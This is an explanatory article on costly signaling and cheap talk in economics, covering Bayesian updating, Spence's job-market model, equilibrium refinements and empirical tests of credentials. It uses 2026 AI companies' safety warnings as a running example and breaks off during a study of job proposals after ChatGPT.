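# Costly signaling and cheap talk as theories of credible communication

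## What it means for a message to be informative

Costly signaling and cheap talk are theories of credible communication between a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not, when the sender might gain by misleading the receiver. A costly signal is an observable action that uses up something the sender values, such as a student spending years on a degree or the owner of a used car promising to pay for its repairs. Cheap talk consists of messages that use up nothing the sender values, commit no one to anything, and cannot be checked by the receiver. Economists developed most of the mathematics from the 1970s on. Biologists took up the same problem in those years to explain, for instance, why a strong deer grows antlers larger than it needs.

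The warnings that AI companies gave in 2026 are an example. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, said that the country's most advanced models were dangerously powerful and needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The companies know things that the government does not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their products, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release those models safely.

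But the companies also had reasons to issue warnings regardless of what they knew. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies seemed to be courting public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, shortly before selling shares to the public. In Crilly's *Security expert* (2026), a security expert had already called Anthropic's warnings pure hype. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, objected when Anthropic's chief executive proposed an antitrust exemption to let rival labs coordinate a slowdown. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg, the proposal felt like bargaining to Sacks, who thought companies should make their own products safe and slow down by themselves if they had to.

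An official deciding whether to believe the warning needs to know how often a company would give the same warning if its evidence were reassuring. Whether the executives are sincere is hard to judge and mostly irrelevant.

### Sender, receiver and type

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a survey chapter for economists, describes the game that most of this literature builds on. A sender learns some fact, called the sender's *type*, that the receiver does not. The receiver starts with a *prior* belief, which assigns a probability to each possible type. The sender then chooses a *signal*, which can be any message or action that the receiver observes. The receiver forms a new belief, the *posterior*, and chooses a response, which ends the game.

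The running example is a used car that is either a peach or a lemon. The seller knows which and can offer a warranty of zero to four months. The buyers see the warranty and name a price. The seller's payoff depends on the car's type, the warranty (the signal) and the price (the response). A long warranty costs the owner of a lemon more than the owner of a peach, because lemons break down. If the signal did not directly affect either side's payoff, the game would be cheap talk.

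In the AI case, the company is the sender and the government is the receiver. The company's type is the evidence it holds. For simplicity, a company is "dangerous" if its evidence points to high danger and "safe" if it points to low danger. A company can therefore be the "dangerous" type even if its model later turns out to be harmless. Treating a company as a single sender is also a simplification. Some of the insiders Mills spoke to think the control problems can be fixed, others want all training of new models to stop, and several fear that their executives will put profit first.

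### How far a message moves belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, fixes how much the receiver should learn. With the vertical bar read as "given":

P(dangerous | warning) = P(warning | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(warning)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are dangerous, so the government's prior that any one company is dangerous is 10%. Half of the dangerous companies give a warning, and so do 5% of the safe ones. That makes 50 warnings from dangerous companies and 45 from safe ones, so a company that warns is dangerous with probability 50/95, or about 53%. If 25% of the safe companies warn instead, and the dangerous ones behave as before, 225 warnings come from safe companies and the probability falls to 50/275, or about 18%.

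The same sum is shorter in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a dangerous type sends the signal divided by the probability that a safe type does. In the first case it is 50% ÷ 5% = 10, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 9. In the second it is 2, which turns the same prior odds into 2 to 9. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A message is informative when its probability differs between types, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the message changes the odds. Alarming wording affects belief only through these probabilities.

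A warning can therefore be both true and uninformative. If every company warned, the dangerous ones would be telling the truth, but the government would still put the probability of danger at 10%. People who dismiss a warning with "they would say that anyway" are making a claim about the denominator of the ratio, the probability that a safe company would warn. That claim can be correct even if the danger is real, and wrong even if the company profits from warning. A motive to warn weakens the message only to the extent that safe companies share the motive and act on it.

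The absence of a warning is also informative. In the first case, 905 companies give no warning and 50 of them are dangerous, so the probability that a silent company is dangerous drops from 10% to about 5.5%. The probabilities after a warning (53%) and after silence (5.5%) average to the original 10% when weighted by how often each occurs. An official who would worry more after a warning should therefore worry a little less after silence.

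Receivers who agree on a message's likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if their priors differ. A ratio of 10 raises a prior of 1% to about 9%, and a prior of 50% to about 91%. Whether receivers act also depends on how sure they need to be. If a government would impose testing only above a probability of one third, a warning that raises its estimate from 10% to 53% would lead to testing, but one that raises it only to 18% would not.

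### Behavior and belief in equilibrium

So far we have simply assumed the 5% and the 25%. In practice they reflect companies' choices, which depend on how the government reacts. If the government starts to believe warnings and to reward the companies that give them, for example with a say in the rules, more safe companies will find it worthwhile to warn. The ratio will then fall, and the government's trust in warnings will no longer be justified. Game theorists look for the points at which this process stops.

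Such a resting point is an *equilibrium*. The usual version in signaling games is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare reduces to three conditions: the sender does as well as possible given how the receiver responds, the receiver does as well as possible given what they believe, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what the sender does. Neither side needs to be honest or trusting, as long as neither has a better option and both are right on average about the other's behavior.

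In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different signals. For example, if all dangerous companies warn and no safe one does, the government's belief that a company is dangerous rises to 100% after a warning and falls to zero after silence. The hard condition to meet is that a safe company must prefer being known as safe to copying the warning. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal and the receiver keeps its prior belief.

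With two types and no randomizing there is nothing else, as Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, points out. If a type may randomize, there are also *partly separating equilibria*, in which the receiver learns something but not everything. Say that all 100 dangerous companies warn, and that 200 of the 900 safe ones do too. A warning then means danger with probability one third, and silence means safety for certain. Why would the number settle at 200? Suppose that one third is just the point at which the government is torn between imposing testing and leaving things alone, that safe companies would like the testing (it might burden their rivals more), and that a warning costs them a little goodwill. If more than 200 of them warned, belief would fall below a third, the government would ignore warnings, and safe companies would be giving up goodwill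 for nothing. If fewer did, the government would act every time and other safe companies would join in. At 200 it can act on just enough warnings for a safe company to come out the same whether it warns or keeps quiet. (The dangerous companies must still find warning worthwhile at that rate, for example because it costs them less.)

A single game often has several equilibria. For the standard model of education as a signal, slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria and some in between. Cheap talk always has at least one equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing, because a sender whose messages are ignored may as well babble, which gives the receiver good reason to keep ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept this logic but doubt that people behave this way when they share a language and have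 no reason to lie. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Much of the multiplicity of equilibria comes from signals that nobody sends. If no company has ever warned and the government would dismiss any warning as hype, no company gains by warning, and the government never has a chance to test its belief. Bayes' rule cannot correct that belief, because the formula divides by the probability of a warning, which is zero. Kreps and Sobel describe a widely used way to rule out some of these equilibria, the *intuitive criterion*. A receiver who sees a signal that nobody is supposed to send should put no weight on the types that could not gain from sending it, however favorably the receiver responded. If one of the remaining types would then do better by sending the signal, the equilibrium fails. For the used car,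 suppose that four months of repairs on a lemon cost more than any price a buyer would pay. Buyers who see an unexpected four-month warranty should conclude that the car is a peach. If the owner of a peach gains from that conclusion, the criterion rules out an equilibrium in which nobody offers a warranty. Kreps and Sobel note critics' objection that the test measures every deviation against the payoffs of the equilibrium it puts in doubt.

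The theory narrows down what can happen but often leaves more than one possible equilibrium. Determining which one a real sender and receiver are in, if any, requires evidence.

### What can make a message credible

Cheap talk is free, non-binding and impossible to check. A message that lacks any one of these properties may be credible. A message with all three can also be credible if the two sides want the same thing.

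Farrell and Rabin give the example of a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she and the firm want the same thing, so she can simply say what she can do and the firm has every reason to believe her. The lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) illustrate shared interests with a bomb disposal squad. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) proves that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey a rough version of the truth. AI companies and governments presumably fall in this middle range. Neither wants a catastrophe, but they disagree about who should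 write the rules and who should bear the cost.

A costly message is informative only if its cost differs between types of sender, or if one type gains more from sending it. If a safe company would pay a fee as readily as a dangerous one, payment leaves the likelihood ratio at 1, however large the fee. In the economist Michael Spence's model, education separates more able workers from less able ones because the more able find studying easier.

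Evidence that a receiver can check does not depend on the sender's motives in the same way. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported these to the US government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists two days before the announcement that the discovery was new and "valid". The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Governments could therefore act on a warning from the same two companies without first working out what those companies stood to gain. A lab that had found no weakness would have had nothing to hand over, so the probability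 of a convincing report from such a lab is close to zero and the likelihood ratio is very large.

The same evidence can be informative about one question and much less informative about another. Mills recalls that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Anyone able to check the proof learns that the model is very capable. They learn much less about whether its makers can control it, because a company with a capable and well-controlled model could have published the same proof. The likelihood ratio is huge for capability and perhaps not far from 1 for control, which was the subject of the September warnings.

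Finally, commitment changes what the sender can do later. A company might sign a contract that makes it pay if it resumes training early, or agree in advance that an outside auditor will publish the test results whatever they show. Its promise is informative to the extent that a company with different evidence would have refused the terms. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The word "may" leaves the company free to do neither, and a company with reassuring evidence could say the same. Actually halting the training of a new model would be harder to imitate, but how much harder depends on what such a company would lose by halting too.

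## How a costly signal separates one type from another

Whether a company with reassuring evidence would copy a pause depends on what it would lose and gain by pausing. Economists first analyzed this tradeoff for job applicants. Employers want able workers, but they cannot tell who is able until well after hiring and have no reason to take an applicant's word for it. But they do know how long each applicant went to school.

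### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer does not know how productive an applicant will be. Finding out can take a while, since a job takes time to learn and training may come first, and the contract may fix the wage in the meantime. The employer therefore offers each applicant a wage equal to the average productivity it expects from people with the same observable traits. Spence calls the traits that applicants cannot change, such as age or sex, *indices*, and those they can change at a cost, such as education, *signals*. The cost includes time and mental strain as well as money. Applicants need not think of themselves as signaling, as long as they weigh the cost of studying against the wages on offer.

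The employer starts with a belief about how schooling relates to productivity and sets wages accordingly. Applicants look at the wages and decide how much to study. The employer hires them, learns how productive they are, revises its belief, and offers new wages to the next group. The market reaches equilibrium when the employer's belief leads applicants to behave in a way that confirms it.

Suppose there are two types of worker. A less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. Schooling doesn't make either type more productive, and an amount *y* of it costs the less able worker *y* and the able worker *y*/2. The employer believes that workers with at least *y*\* of schooling are able and that the rest are not, so it pays 2 to those with at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

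Schooling below *y*\* does not raise the wage, and schooling beyond *y*\* does not raise it further, so each worker chooses between no schooling, which leaves 1, and exactly *y*\*. The less able worker would have 2 − *y*\* left after the cost of schooling, and chooses none if this is below 1, which means *y*\* > 1. The able worker would have 2 − *y*\*/2 left, and chooses *y*\* if this is above 1, which means *y*\* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types.

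| Required schooling | Less able worker's wage minus cost, if they study | Able worker's wage minus cost, if they study | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | both types |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | only the able |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | nobody |

With a requirement of 0.5, the employer pays everyone 2 and discovers that its graduates are worth less than that on average. With 2.5, it pays everyone 1 and discovers that its uneducated workers are worth more. Either way it has to change its mind. With 1.5, every graduate produces 2 and every non-graduate produces 1, just as the employer expected. (At exactly 1 or 2, one type does equally well either way, and the types still separate if that type happens to choose the right option.)

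### Why the size of the cost is not enough

In this example, convincing the employer is worth 1 to either type, because it raises the wage from 1 to 2. A schooling requirement separates the types if meeting it costs the less able more than 1 and the able less than 1. If schooling costs both types *y*, no requirement can satisfy both conditions. Both types would meet a requirement below 1, neither would meet one above 1, and at exactly 1 both would be indifferent, so no requirement gives them a reason to act differently.

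Making school ten times as expensive for everybody would change nothing of substance. With a cost of 10*y* for both types, the employer would still learn nothing. With costs of 10*y* and 5*y*, requirements between 0.1 and 0.2 would separate the types, and the workers' bills would be the same as before. In general, if the less able pay *a*₁ per unit of schooling and the able pay *a*₂, the types separate when

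1/*a*₁ < *y*\* < 1/*a*₂

At the bottom of that range, the able spend *a*₂/*a*₁ in total, which is a half in Spence's example. If studying cost them a hundredth of what it cost everyone else, they would need to spend only 0.01, and the employer could still tell the types apart perfectly. The less able are deterred by a cost of 1 that they never pay, so adding up what graduates spent would not measure what deters the less able. Similarly, we cannot tell from the revenue an AI company gave up by pausing how much a company with different evidence would have lost, or whether it would have minded the loss.

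Spence points out that a difference in cost is necessary to separate types but not always enough. Suppose schools offer only one or three units of education. Three units would cost an able worker 1.5, more than the raise is worth. One unit would cost a less able worker exactly the value of the raise, so it would not reliably keep them out. If education raised productivity a great deal relative to its cost, everyone would get a lot of it and employers might learn little from it. The cost also has to fall with the specific ability the employer cares about, so the same diploma may be informative for one job and useless for another.

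Economists call the general requirement the *single-crossing condition*. Take two job offers, one of which demands more schooling and pays more. The condition holds if, whenever a less able worker is willing to choose the more demanding offer, an able worker strictly prefers it. The name comes from a graph with schooling along the bottom and wages up the side. Through any point on it, draw a line connecting the combinations that a given worker likes equally well. The less able worker needs an extra wage of 1 for each extra unit of schooling, so their line has a slope of 1. The able worker's line has a slope of 1/2. Two such lines can cross only once. For a more general payoff *u*, which depends on the worker's type, schooling *y* and wage *w*, the slope is

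−(∂*u*/∂*y*) ÷ (∂*u*/∂*w*)

and the usual way to guarantee single crossing is to assume that this slope falls as ability rises.

Kreps and Sobel show that when the condition holds, a more able type never sends a smaller signal than a less able type in any equilibrium, although they may send the same one. They also describe Alan Grafen's model of animal signals as virtually identical to Spence's. But they warn that the condition is not universal and is unnatural in, for instance, models of litigation.

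Schooling might also fail to separate the able from the less able. An able person finds studying easier but may have more profitable things to do with the years it takes. If those lost opportunities outweighed the greater ease of studying, school would be less of a burden for the less able, and a long education would no longer be good evidence of ability.

### Many equilibria in one market

The range from 1 to 2 contains infinitely many separating equilibria. Spence's market can also have equilibria in which the employer learns nothing from schooling. Let *q* be the share of workers who are less able. An employer who cannot tell the types apart pays everyone the average product, 2 − *q*, which is 1.5 if half the workers are less able.

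Suppose that half of them are, and that the employer regards anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling as able but draws no conclusion from a lack of schooling. An able worker can then earn 1.5 without studying, or 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after costs by studying. Nobody studies. The employer never meets anyone with 1.5 units and so never finds out whether it was right about them. Yet 1.5 is also one of the requirements that separated the types earlier. The only change is in what the employer thinks of people who did *not* go to school. (In general, this equilibrium needs a requirement above 2*q*.)

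There are also equilibria in which everyone studies and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the employer is sure that anyone with less than 0.4 units is less able, and regards everyone else as average. A less able worker who studies then nets 1.1 and an able one nets 1.3, while either would get 1 by skipping school, so everyone gets the 0.4 units. This works for any requirement below 1 − *q*, and does not require the types to have different costs. Spence concludes that a stable job requirement may carry no information and serve no function. An employer's insistence on a credential is therefore poor evidence that the credential distinguishes able workers from less able ones.

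Two groups with the same abilities can also end up in different equilibria. In Spence's example, employers require 1.1 units of schooling from men and 1.9 from women before they regard them as able, even though both groups have the same mix of abilities and the same schooling costs. Able men and women both earn a wage of 2, but after paying for school an able man keeps 1.45 and an able woman keeps 1.05. The employers are not prejudiced. They judge each group by its own record, which is consistent with the requirement they set for it.

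### The cheapest way to separate

More than one set of beliefs can last in Spence's loop. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, narrowed the choice with the intuitive criterion, under which receivers rule out any type that could not have gained from an unexpected signal. In the version of the job market that Noldeke and van Damme (1990) describe, a worker who knows their own productivity chooses a level of schooling, two firms observe it and bid for the worker, and the worker takes the higher bid. The only equilibrium that meets the criterion is the least wasteful separating equilibrium, which economists call the *Riley outcome* after John Riley. With Spence's numbers, the less able get no schooling and the able get exactly 1 unit, just enough that the less able would not gain by copying them.

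The equilibrium with a requirement of 1.5, which leaves the able with 1.25 and the less able with 1, shows why the others fail. If a worker has 1.2 units of schooling instead, the employer should conclude that the worker is able. A less able worker would have at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 left, even if the employer were fooled, and would have done better by getting no schooling. An able worker would have 1.4 left if the employer recognized them, so no able worker would get 1.5 units. The same reasoning lowers the requirement to 1 but no further, because a less able worker could gain by getting 0.9 units and passing for able.

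The equilibrium in which nobody studies also fails. If half the workers are less able, everyone earns 1.5. A worwho gets 0.7 units of education could end up with at most 1.3 if less able, but with 1.65 if able. Only an able worker could gain by studying this much, so the employer should conclude that a worker who does this is able.

With three or more types, the intuitive criterion can be too weak. Suppose there is a third, outstanding type who produces 3 and pays *y*/3 for schooling, and the three types are equally common. In one equilibrium, the less able and the able both skip school and earn 1.5, while the outstanding get 3 units and keep 2 after costs. If an able worker got 0.8 units to stand out, the intuitive criterion would not let the employer rule out that the worker was less able, because a less able worker whom the employer mistook for outstanding would keep 2.2. The employer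 may therefore keep assuming that anyone with 0.8 units is less able, so the able have no reason to get them.

The stricter test, *D1*, grew out of Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987). It compares the wages that would tempt each type to deviate. A less able worker would gain from choosing 0.8 units only at a wage above 2.3, an outstanding worker only above about 2.27, and an able worker at any wage above 1.9. Any wage that tempts one of the others also tempts the able worker, and some wages tempt only the able worker. Under D1, the employer should therefore be certain that a worker who chooses 0.8 units is able, and pay 2. That leaves the able worker with 1.6 instead of 1.5, so the equilibrium fails.

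Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, proved that D1 selects the least costly separating outcome in a broad class of games with single crossing, if sufficiently costly signals exist. In this outcome, the lowest type does what it would do if everyone knew its type, and each higher type sends the signal it likes best among those that no lower type would copy. For the three types above, this gives schooling of 0, 1 and 3.

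The types may not fully separate if no available signal is costly enough. Suppose schools offer at most 1.8 units, so outstanding workers cannot get the 3 units they need to stand out. Able workers now prefer to join them at the maximum, where both types earn the average wage of 2.5. An able worker keeps 1.6 there, compared with 1.5 from separating at 1 unit. The employer can still identify the less able, but cannot tell the other two types apart. Exams with an easy top grade likewise fail to distinguish the outstanding from the able.

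A small change in the numbers makes the Riley outcome look strange, which raises doubts about these tests. Suppose only one worker in a hundred is less able. With no schooling, everyone would earn 1.99. But an able worker who got 0.015 units of schooling could keep up to 1.9925, while a less able one could keep at most 1.985, so the equilibrium without schooling fails the intuitive criterion. In the only equilibrium that passes, 99% of the workers each spend 0.5 to distinguish themselves from the other 1%. If that 1% disappeared, the spending would fall to zero at once. Kreps and Sobel, who make the point with used cars, call this perhaps the least intuitively appealing feature of the theory.

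The critics' objection to the criterion applies here too, because the argument depends on the wage of 1.99 staying available. Once employers treat 0.015 units of schooling as proof of ability, they will treat a lack of schooling as proof of the opposite and pay unschooled workers 1. A less able worker would then gladly get 0.015 units, which would therefore no longer prove ability. Kreps and Sobel report that a rival test, by Mailath and colleagues, selects pooling in such cases. Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, propose another, which allows for several similar types deviating together and avoids selecting separation where it makes no sense. So Riley himself doubts that the Riley outcome is always the right one. But Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, show that in a standard class of games the Riley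 outcome is the only one safe from deviations that a receiver could interpret unambiguously.

All these tests assume a receiver who reasons carefully about signals that never occur. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) instead studied players that use simple learning algorithms to adjust step by step toward higher payoffs. In small games with a single separating equilibrium, all four algorithms reliably found it. In games whose only equilibrium was partly separating, three of the four failed to settle on it, and the fourth succeeded only from some starting points.

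What mattered was whether the equilibrium was *strict*, meaning that each side would do worse by switching to anything else. Equilibria with separation can be strict, but so can equilibria with pooling, and the algorithms often settled on those too. Learning of this kind therefore favors clear-cut outcomes over mixtures, which is not the same as favoring informative ones. (Some models of evolution in large populations do have stable mixtures.)

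### Signals that cost every type the same

Equal costs prevented separation in Spence's market because both types also gained the same from convincing the employer. If one type gains more, a signal with the same price for everyone can separate them. Write *G* for what a sender gains by convincing the receiver that it is the high type, and *c* for the common cost. The types separate if

*G* of the low type < *c* < *G* of the high type

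The single-crossing condition also covers this case, because it depends only on how much of the signal each type would accept in exchange for a better response. The high type may accept more either because the signal hurts it less or because it wants the response more.

The classic example is advertising that contains no information about the product. In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson asked why companies spend so much on it. His answer relies on goods whose quality buyers discover only by using them. Anyone can sell such a product once, but only the maker of a good one can expect customers to come back, so that maker gains more from a first sale.

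Suppose a convincing launch would bring a new shampoo a million buyers, and the company earns $2 on each bottle. If the shampoo is good, every buyer comes back for four more bottles, and the launch is worth $10 million. If it is bad, nobody comes back, and the launch is worth $2 million. An advertising campaign that costs between $2 million and $10 million is therefore worthwhile only for the good shampoo. Buyers can ignore the content of the advertisements, as long as they notice that the campaign was expensive and understand that the maker of a bad shampoo would have lost money on it.

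Repeat purchases do not guarantee this result. Suppose the bad shampoo is so cheap to make that it earns $11 a bottle. A single round of sales to a million disappointed customers brings in $11 million, more than the good shampoo earns from all five rounds. The maker of the bad shampoo would be willing to pay more for the campaign than the maker of the good one, so buyers could not take an expensive campaign as a sign of quality. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed Nelson's idea into a formal model in which a company can signal through its introductory price as well as its advertising. A company with a good product looks for the combination of the two that deters imitators at the lowest cost to itself.

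Governments use similar signals to deter attacks. A military exercise may cost a government the same whether or not it would fight for a territory, but a government that would fight values the territory more. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of spending, which economists call *burning money*. Ordinarily, a determined government has to spend enough that a less determined one would not copy it.

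They then change one assumption and let the government bind itself to a rule before it knows how determined it will be, such as a law that links certain conditions to certain visible actions. The government can then no longer bluff, so the cheapest action that an adversary can observe is enough to signal its determination. If the government is likely to turn out determined, the best rule has it spend money only when it is not determined, because that happens less often. An adversary who sees no spending should then expect a fight. Spending was useful only because it made different types behave differently, and a binding rule can achieve this at almost no cost.

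A pause in AI development may be more like the shampoo campaign than like schooling, because a company might lose about the same revenue by halting training whether or not its evidence is alarming. In that case, the pause could separate the types only if a company with alarming evidence would gain more from convincing the government, for example because it cared more about getting its rivals to stop too.

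### The cost to everyone of being able to signal

A signal that separates types can still leave every sender worse off. In Spence's market with equal numbers of each type, everyone would earn 1.5 if nobody could go to school. With a schooling requirement of 1.5, the less able earn 1 and the able keep 1.25 after costs. The employer gains nothing, since it pays workers what they produce in both cases. Workers still produce 1.5 on average, but a quarter of that now goes on schooling that teaches them nothing useful.

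Nobody in this market is making a mistake. An able worker who skipped schooling would look less able and earn 1. To skip schooling without losing pay, able workers would have to persuade the employer to stop judging ability by it, and no single worker can do that.

The Riley outcome reduces the waste but may not remove the problem. The table shows the results when the requirement is 1, the lowest that separates the types.

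| Share of less able workers | Everyone's pay without signaling | Less able worker, with signaling | Able worker after costs, with signaling | Average after costs, with signaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.495 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

In this example, able workers gain from signaling only if they are a minority. When 80% of workers are less able, an able worker would earn only 1.2 without signaling, so it is worth spending 0.5 to be distinguished from the rest. Spence gives the general condition: some separating equilibrium benefits the able if *q* > *a*₂/*a*₁. The lower their signaling cost relative to that of less able workers, the larger their share of the workforce can be while they still gain. But the average worker loses in every row, and loses most when few workers are less able, because each able worker still spends 0.5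 and there are more of them.

These figures assume that knowing who is able only changes how wages are divided. Spence concedes that this is too harsh if employers can use the information to match people to suitable jobs. Without signals, good workers may also leave the market. Riley, in *Silver Signals*, recalls George Akerlof's argument that owners of good used cars keep them rather than sell at an average price, which lowers the average further, until perhaps only the worst cars are for sale.

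The same thing can happen in the last row of the table. Suppose able workers could earn 1.4 by working for themselves. They would turn down the average wage of 1.2, leaving the less able to earn 1. With signaling, the less able still earn 1, but the able take jobs and keep 1.5, so it helps the able and harms nobody. Real schooling presumably also teaches people something, and economists have long argued over how much of the wage premium that learning explains.

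The sender's cost is also not always a loss to society. Suppose that half the workers are less able and the government taxes schooling at 1 per unit. A unit now costs the less able 2 and the able 1.5, so requiring 0.5 units is enough to deter the less able. Each able worker's schooling costs 0.75, of which 0.5 is tax. If the government shares the revenue equally among all workers, everyone receives 0.25. The able end up with 1.5, as they did without the tax, while the less able have 1.25 instead of 1.

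## Tests of costly signaling in diplomas and job applications

People with more schooling earn more, as Spence's model predicts, but this would also be true if schools just taught useful skills, which economists call the *human capital* explanation. Employers may pay graduates more for what they learned, for what the diploma reveals about them, or for both, and we can't tell which from average wages. A test has to compare equally productive people with and without the credential. If employers still pay the holders more, the difference must come from what employers infer from the credential.

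Exams with a pass mark create such people by accident, because someone who barely passes knows about as much as someone who barely fails.

### Credentials at the pass mark

Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, used differences in the pass marks that American states set for the same exam. The GED is a set of five tests that high school dropouts can take to earn a substitute for a diploma. The fee was at most about $50, so the main burden was studying and sitting through almost eight hours of tests. In 1990, New York and Florida required an average score of at least 45 and no score below 40. Virginia and many other states required the same average but accepted scores as low as 35. A dropout who averaged 46 with a lowest score of 37 therefore got the certificate in Virginia but not in New York.

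The study used Social Security records to find the 1995 earnings of 80,000 people who had taken the tests in 1990, when they were 16 to 21. Since wages differ between states for many reasons, Tyler and colleagues also compared people who had scored high enough to pass in any state. The certificate can't explain a wage gap between states among those people.

| White test-takers' average earnings in 1995 | More lenient states | New York and Florida | Gap |
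|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that pass only in the more lenient states | $9,628 | $7,849 | $1,779 |
| Scores that pass in both | $9,981 | $9,676 | $305 |

Subtracting $305 from $1,779 leaves about $1,473 a year, or 19%, as the value of the certificate itself. A separate comparison using Texas and three other states with an even looser rule gave $1,531. A third gave $907, or about 10%, but this probably understates the effect because some people counted as lacking a certificate had retaken the tests and passed.

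These estimates are imprecise. Only 653 white test-takers held a certificate that New York would have refused them, and the standard error on the $1,473 estimate is $678, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about $140 to $2,800. Candidates in lenient states might also have stopped trying once they expected to pass, which would put some abler people among those who barely passed. Under the least favorable assumption about this behavior, the $1,473 estimate falls to $612, although the other two estimates fall by only 10% and 3%. The timing is also a little odd, because certificate holders in the table's comparison earned less than non-holders for the first two years and pulled ahead later. A signal should matter most at the start, when employers know least about a worker, unless its main use is to get people into jobs where pay grows.

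None of the three comparisons showed a statistically significant gain for minority dropouts. Tyler and colleagues offer two possible reasons. In Florida, about 17% of the young minority men who earned a GED in 1995 did so in prison, compared with 4% of young white men, and a prison record may cancel out the certificate's value. Government training programs may also have accounted for 37% of the GEDs that minority dropouts earned, against 12% for white dropouts. If a program more or less requires its participants to take the tests, passing them is weaker evidence of a person's drive. This second explanation would fit signaling theory well, but the percentages are rough estimates, and neither explanation could be tested with the data.

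Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, looked at ordinary diplomas instead. Some states require students to pass an exit exam to graduate. A diploma itself cannot make anyone more productive, so a jump in earnings at the pass mark would have to come from signaling. Clark and Martorell used school and earnings records from Florida and Texas and found little sign of a jump. In the working-paper version, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out an effect larger than 5% or 6% when they combined the two states. That limit is well below the raw difference in earnings between people with and without diplomas, and below earlier estimates that tried to adjust for other differences between the groups.

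The estimated gain in pay is 10% to 19% for a GED but almost zero for a regular diploma. This may be partly because a credential raises pay only by as much as it changes the employer's estimate of the applicant, given everything else the employer knows. A student who fails an exit exam by a point has spent about as long in high school as one who passes by a point, and can say so in an interview. A dropout with a low GED score may have little else to show an employer. The GED estimates apply only to these least skilled holders, and Tyler and colleagues cite other work that found no gain for dropouts who left school with stronger skills.

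Chance may account for some of the rest. A true GED effect of 5%, or about $400 a year, would lie within the error margins of the $1,473 and $907 estimates, but not of the $1,531 one. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared Texans who passed before the state raised its standard in 1997 with Texans who failed afterwards on the same scores, and found that the certificate had no measurable effect on earnings. They suggest that Texas had kept its pass mark low for so long that the certificate may have meant little to employers there. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the $1,531 estimate, because Texas supplied about half of the white test-takers on the lenient side of that comparison.

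The diploma study is the more convincing of the two because it compares students within a state and gives a more precise estimate. But it is only weak evidence against Spence's theory, because a student who fails by a point has put in the same effort as one who passes by a point. Employers could be learning a great deal from twelve years of school and nothing more from the diploma. To test the role of cost, we would want a signal whose cost suddenly collapsed while little else changed.

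### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post and understood the task. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. The researchers gave no credit for tailoring to a proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same person. They also used the website's click records to measure how long each applicant took between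 opening the post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. That was a substantial amount, since prices in the sample ranged from $30 to $250 and averaged $149. Employers had good reason to pay more for higher-scoring proposals, because freelancers who spent more time on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully.

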